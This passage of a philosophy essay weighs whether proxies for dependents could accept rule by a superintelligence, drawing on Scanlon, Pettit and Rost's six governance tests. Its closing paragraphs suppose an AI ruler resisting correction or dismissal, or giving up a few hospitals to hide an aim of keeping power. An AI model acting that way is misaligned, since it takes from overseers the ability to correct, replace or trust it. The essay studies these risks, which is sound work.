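In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every set of principles that allowed it. A baby cannot reject a principle, and neither can Bridget. For such people, Scanlon suggested asking what a trustee could reasonably reject on their behalf.

He compared objections one by one instead of adding them up. In his example, a technician at a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match watched by millions. However many viewers there are, their disappointment does not outweigh his pain. Similarly, small improvements for billions of people could not outweigh Bridget's complaint if the charter left her neglected for fifty years.

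But a child who would die without the charter also has a trustee, whose complaint against refusing it is at least as serious. If a revocable charter would also save the child, Bridget's trustee can reasonably reject permanence, and the child's trustee has no strong reason to insist on it. If only a permanent charter would save the child, the case is hard to settle by Scanlon's method, because her death without it would be certain while Bridget's neglect is only possible, and philosophers disagree about how to compare certain and possible harms.

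Such a trustee can't settle the matter permanently, either. If she has no reasonable objection this year, the ruler may govern this year, but she could have a very good objection in thirty years. Under the charter, that objection would change nothing unless the ruler chose to listen.

### If the ruler is kind

A ruler might satisfy all these theories for decades by governing well, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still object to its position. As Barrett and Schmidt explain Pettit's view, someone dominates another person if he has uncontrolled power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it. The slave of a gentle master may go years without a beating, but he still has to keep his master in a good mood. Under the charter, parents whose child needed the ruler's medicine might hesitate to criticize the ruler, even if it had never punished a critic.

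This objection is harder to apply to Bridget, because she depends on others under any arrangement. Her brother could move her to another town, and she couldn't stop him. If that power counts as domination, she can never be free of it, and the charter would only change who dominates her.

But other people control her brother's power. A court can replace him, a social worker can visit and a neighbour can report him. Pettit holds, in Rost's summary, that state power avoids domination only when citizens have "equally shared control" over it. Bridget cannot exercise her share, but other people can use theirs for her. It seems reasonable to say that nobody dominates a dependent if independent people who care about her can stop whoever holds power over her. Sometimes they fail, as Carrie Buck's lawyer did. Under the charter, the judge, the social worker and the neighbour could not restrain the ruler,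 because they would all live under its power too.

### Rost's six tests

Rost's April 2026 preprint combines several of these worries. In the milder arrangement he tests, a superintelligence would have one limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it and would have to reauthorize it periodically. He expressly excludes world government. The four failures he calls structural would persist however people built the system.

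| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| **Accountability** | Can people see what it does, make it explain itself and penalize it? | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but better technology might help |
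| **Non-domination** | Can the governed contest and control its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| **Subsidiarity** | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| **Institutional resilience** | Could the rest of government carry on if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might repair |

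Rost argues that in ordinary institutions, the safeguards of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination work independently. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question and eventually replace its governor. With a superintelligence, all three safeguards would fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the system is doing.

Rost contrasts this with the dictators of the Roman Republic, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the system worked as long as a dictator was not vastly more capable than his fellow citizens, shared their customs and would have suffered for defying them.

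He also expects limits on the superintelligence's task to erode. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it had done the previous ones well, a crisis might push it beyond its mandate, or the limits of the mandate might be unclear. A proxy who accepted the mild arrangement for Leila could later find her living under something close to the charter.

Rost runs an organization that studies the governance of advanced AI, which he discloses as a competing interest. One obvious objection to his paper is that he took his tests from democratic theory, so an undemocratic ruler would be expected to fail them. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while a secret algorithm that Wisconsin judges used in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. These results show that the tests can be used to distinguish between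 institutions, but they won't persuade someone who thinks that only results matter. Rost calls the appeal to results the strongest case for government by AI, but he answers that people would still need an independent way to tell whether the results were good.

His standard is also very strict. He rejects any proposal that fails even one of the six tests, yet he concedes that existing institutions do not satisfy them all perfectly. It would be fairer to ask how badly an arrangement fails and whether anyone could repair it.

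The argument also overlooks dependents. Rost writes that nobody has examined the assumption of comparable minds because it has always held, but it has never held for infants or people like Bridget, who cannot follow a minister's reasons. Laws against killing babies are still legitimate, so a ruler can have legitimate authority over someone who can't understand its reasoning.

Dependents have usually had other people, about as clever as their rulers, who could understand the government for them. If Rost's argument takes this into account, it becomes more worrying for Bridget than for most adults. She would understand her government no less than she does now, but her brother might no longer understand it well enough to protect her.

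### Terms that proxies could demand

The three proxies might change their minds if each dependent had a real version of Scanlon's imaginary trustee, an advocate whom the ruler could not choose, pay or dismiss. The advocate could suspend a decision until a human court had heard the case. Harold's advocate could make the judges read his statement before the ruler treated his brain. Bridget's could visit her without warning, and Leila's could question what her school taught about the ruler.

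But a superintelligence might win most arguments whether or not it was right. The court could place the burden of proof on the ruler and reject any decision the ruler failed to justify in terms the judges could follow. That would block some good decisions, including some that would have saved lives. The scheme would also need 2.3 million advocates for the world's children alone, at one advocate for every thousand children.

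Proxies could also list things the ruler may not do. Kant's rule against using a child suggests that the ruler should never alter a dependent's brain, or separate her from people she loves, to make her easier to govern. Bridget would stay with her brother, and Leila could read what the ruler's critics wrote. If the ruler treated Harold's dementia, it could restore his memory but not change his opinion of AI.

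The ruler should not raise children itself, either. *Political Parenthood*, a book chapter that draws on Kant and Rawls, argues that children can have justice only if wide authority over their lives belongs to a few people who are close to them and look after only a few children. But any list of such limits has unclear edges. Food policy affects children's bodies, and in an epidemic the ruler might save many children by overruling their parents. Exceptions tend to grow, so each should expire within weeks unless a human court renews it.

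Leila would also need an effective right to refuse the ruler when she gains capacity, and so would Harold if a cure restored his. This right contradicts the charter, and it may be impossible to grant to individuals. A ruler that prevents engineered plagues can't exempt Leila from the ban on making them. She could refuse its medicine, schools and advice, much as the Amish refuse high school, but she would still live under its criminal law.

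A territory outside the ruler's control would give her somewhere to go. It would need farmland, hospitals and enough people to run them. She might have to leave her family to live there. The ruler would also have to trust the inhabitants not to build dangerous weapons. If it insisted on inspections, the territory would not be entirely outside its control. The territory would do little to help Bridget, who could go only if her brother took her.

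Refusing together would be more practical. Suppose all adults vote on the ruler every six years, and its power lapses unless a majority renews it. Leila could vote from eighteen. She might lose every time, but so might any citizen of a democracy. Compulsory renewal, which Rost builds into his milder case, is safer than a right of dismissal that people must organize to use, because the ruler's power would end even if people were too frightened or divided to act.

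The right would still be useless if nobody knew how to run a hospital or a power station without the ruler. For the right to be usable, people would have to keep training doctors who were less capable than the ruler and let them treat real patients, some of whom would suffer from the worse care.

Bridget will never use a right of refusal, so her brother could demand that she always have a human guardian with the power to inspect her care and move her. When he died, a court would appoint someone else. Harold's daughter would do the same job for him, and Leila's parents already do it and will until she grows up. Dwyer argues that a ward can have a right to her guardian's authority, but that no guardian has a right to it himself. The case for a human guardian is therefore that other people can understand his decisions and replace him if he decides badly, not that humans are entitled to run Bridget's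 life.

Human guardians can be lazy or cruel, and a superintelligence might notice Bridget's bruises long before a social worker did. It could report the bruises to a human court, which would decide whether to remove her guardian.

All these terms would depend on the ruler's compliance. Rost considers why a system might accept correction. It might value being correctable, but that assumes its builders have already solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligence that people wanted. Rost leaves open whether it might conclude on its own that keeping human trust was worth the constraint.

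Proxies would want evidence before handing over power they could not take back. They could ask for a trial in which the system ran one city's hospitals for a few years and the city then dismissed it. If the system resisted, everyone would learn, with fairly little harm done, that it could not be trusted to give up power. They would learn much less if it left, because a system that meant to keep power later would also give up a few hospitals when asked.
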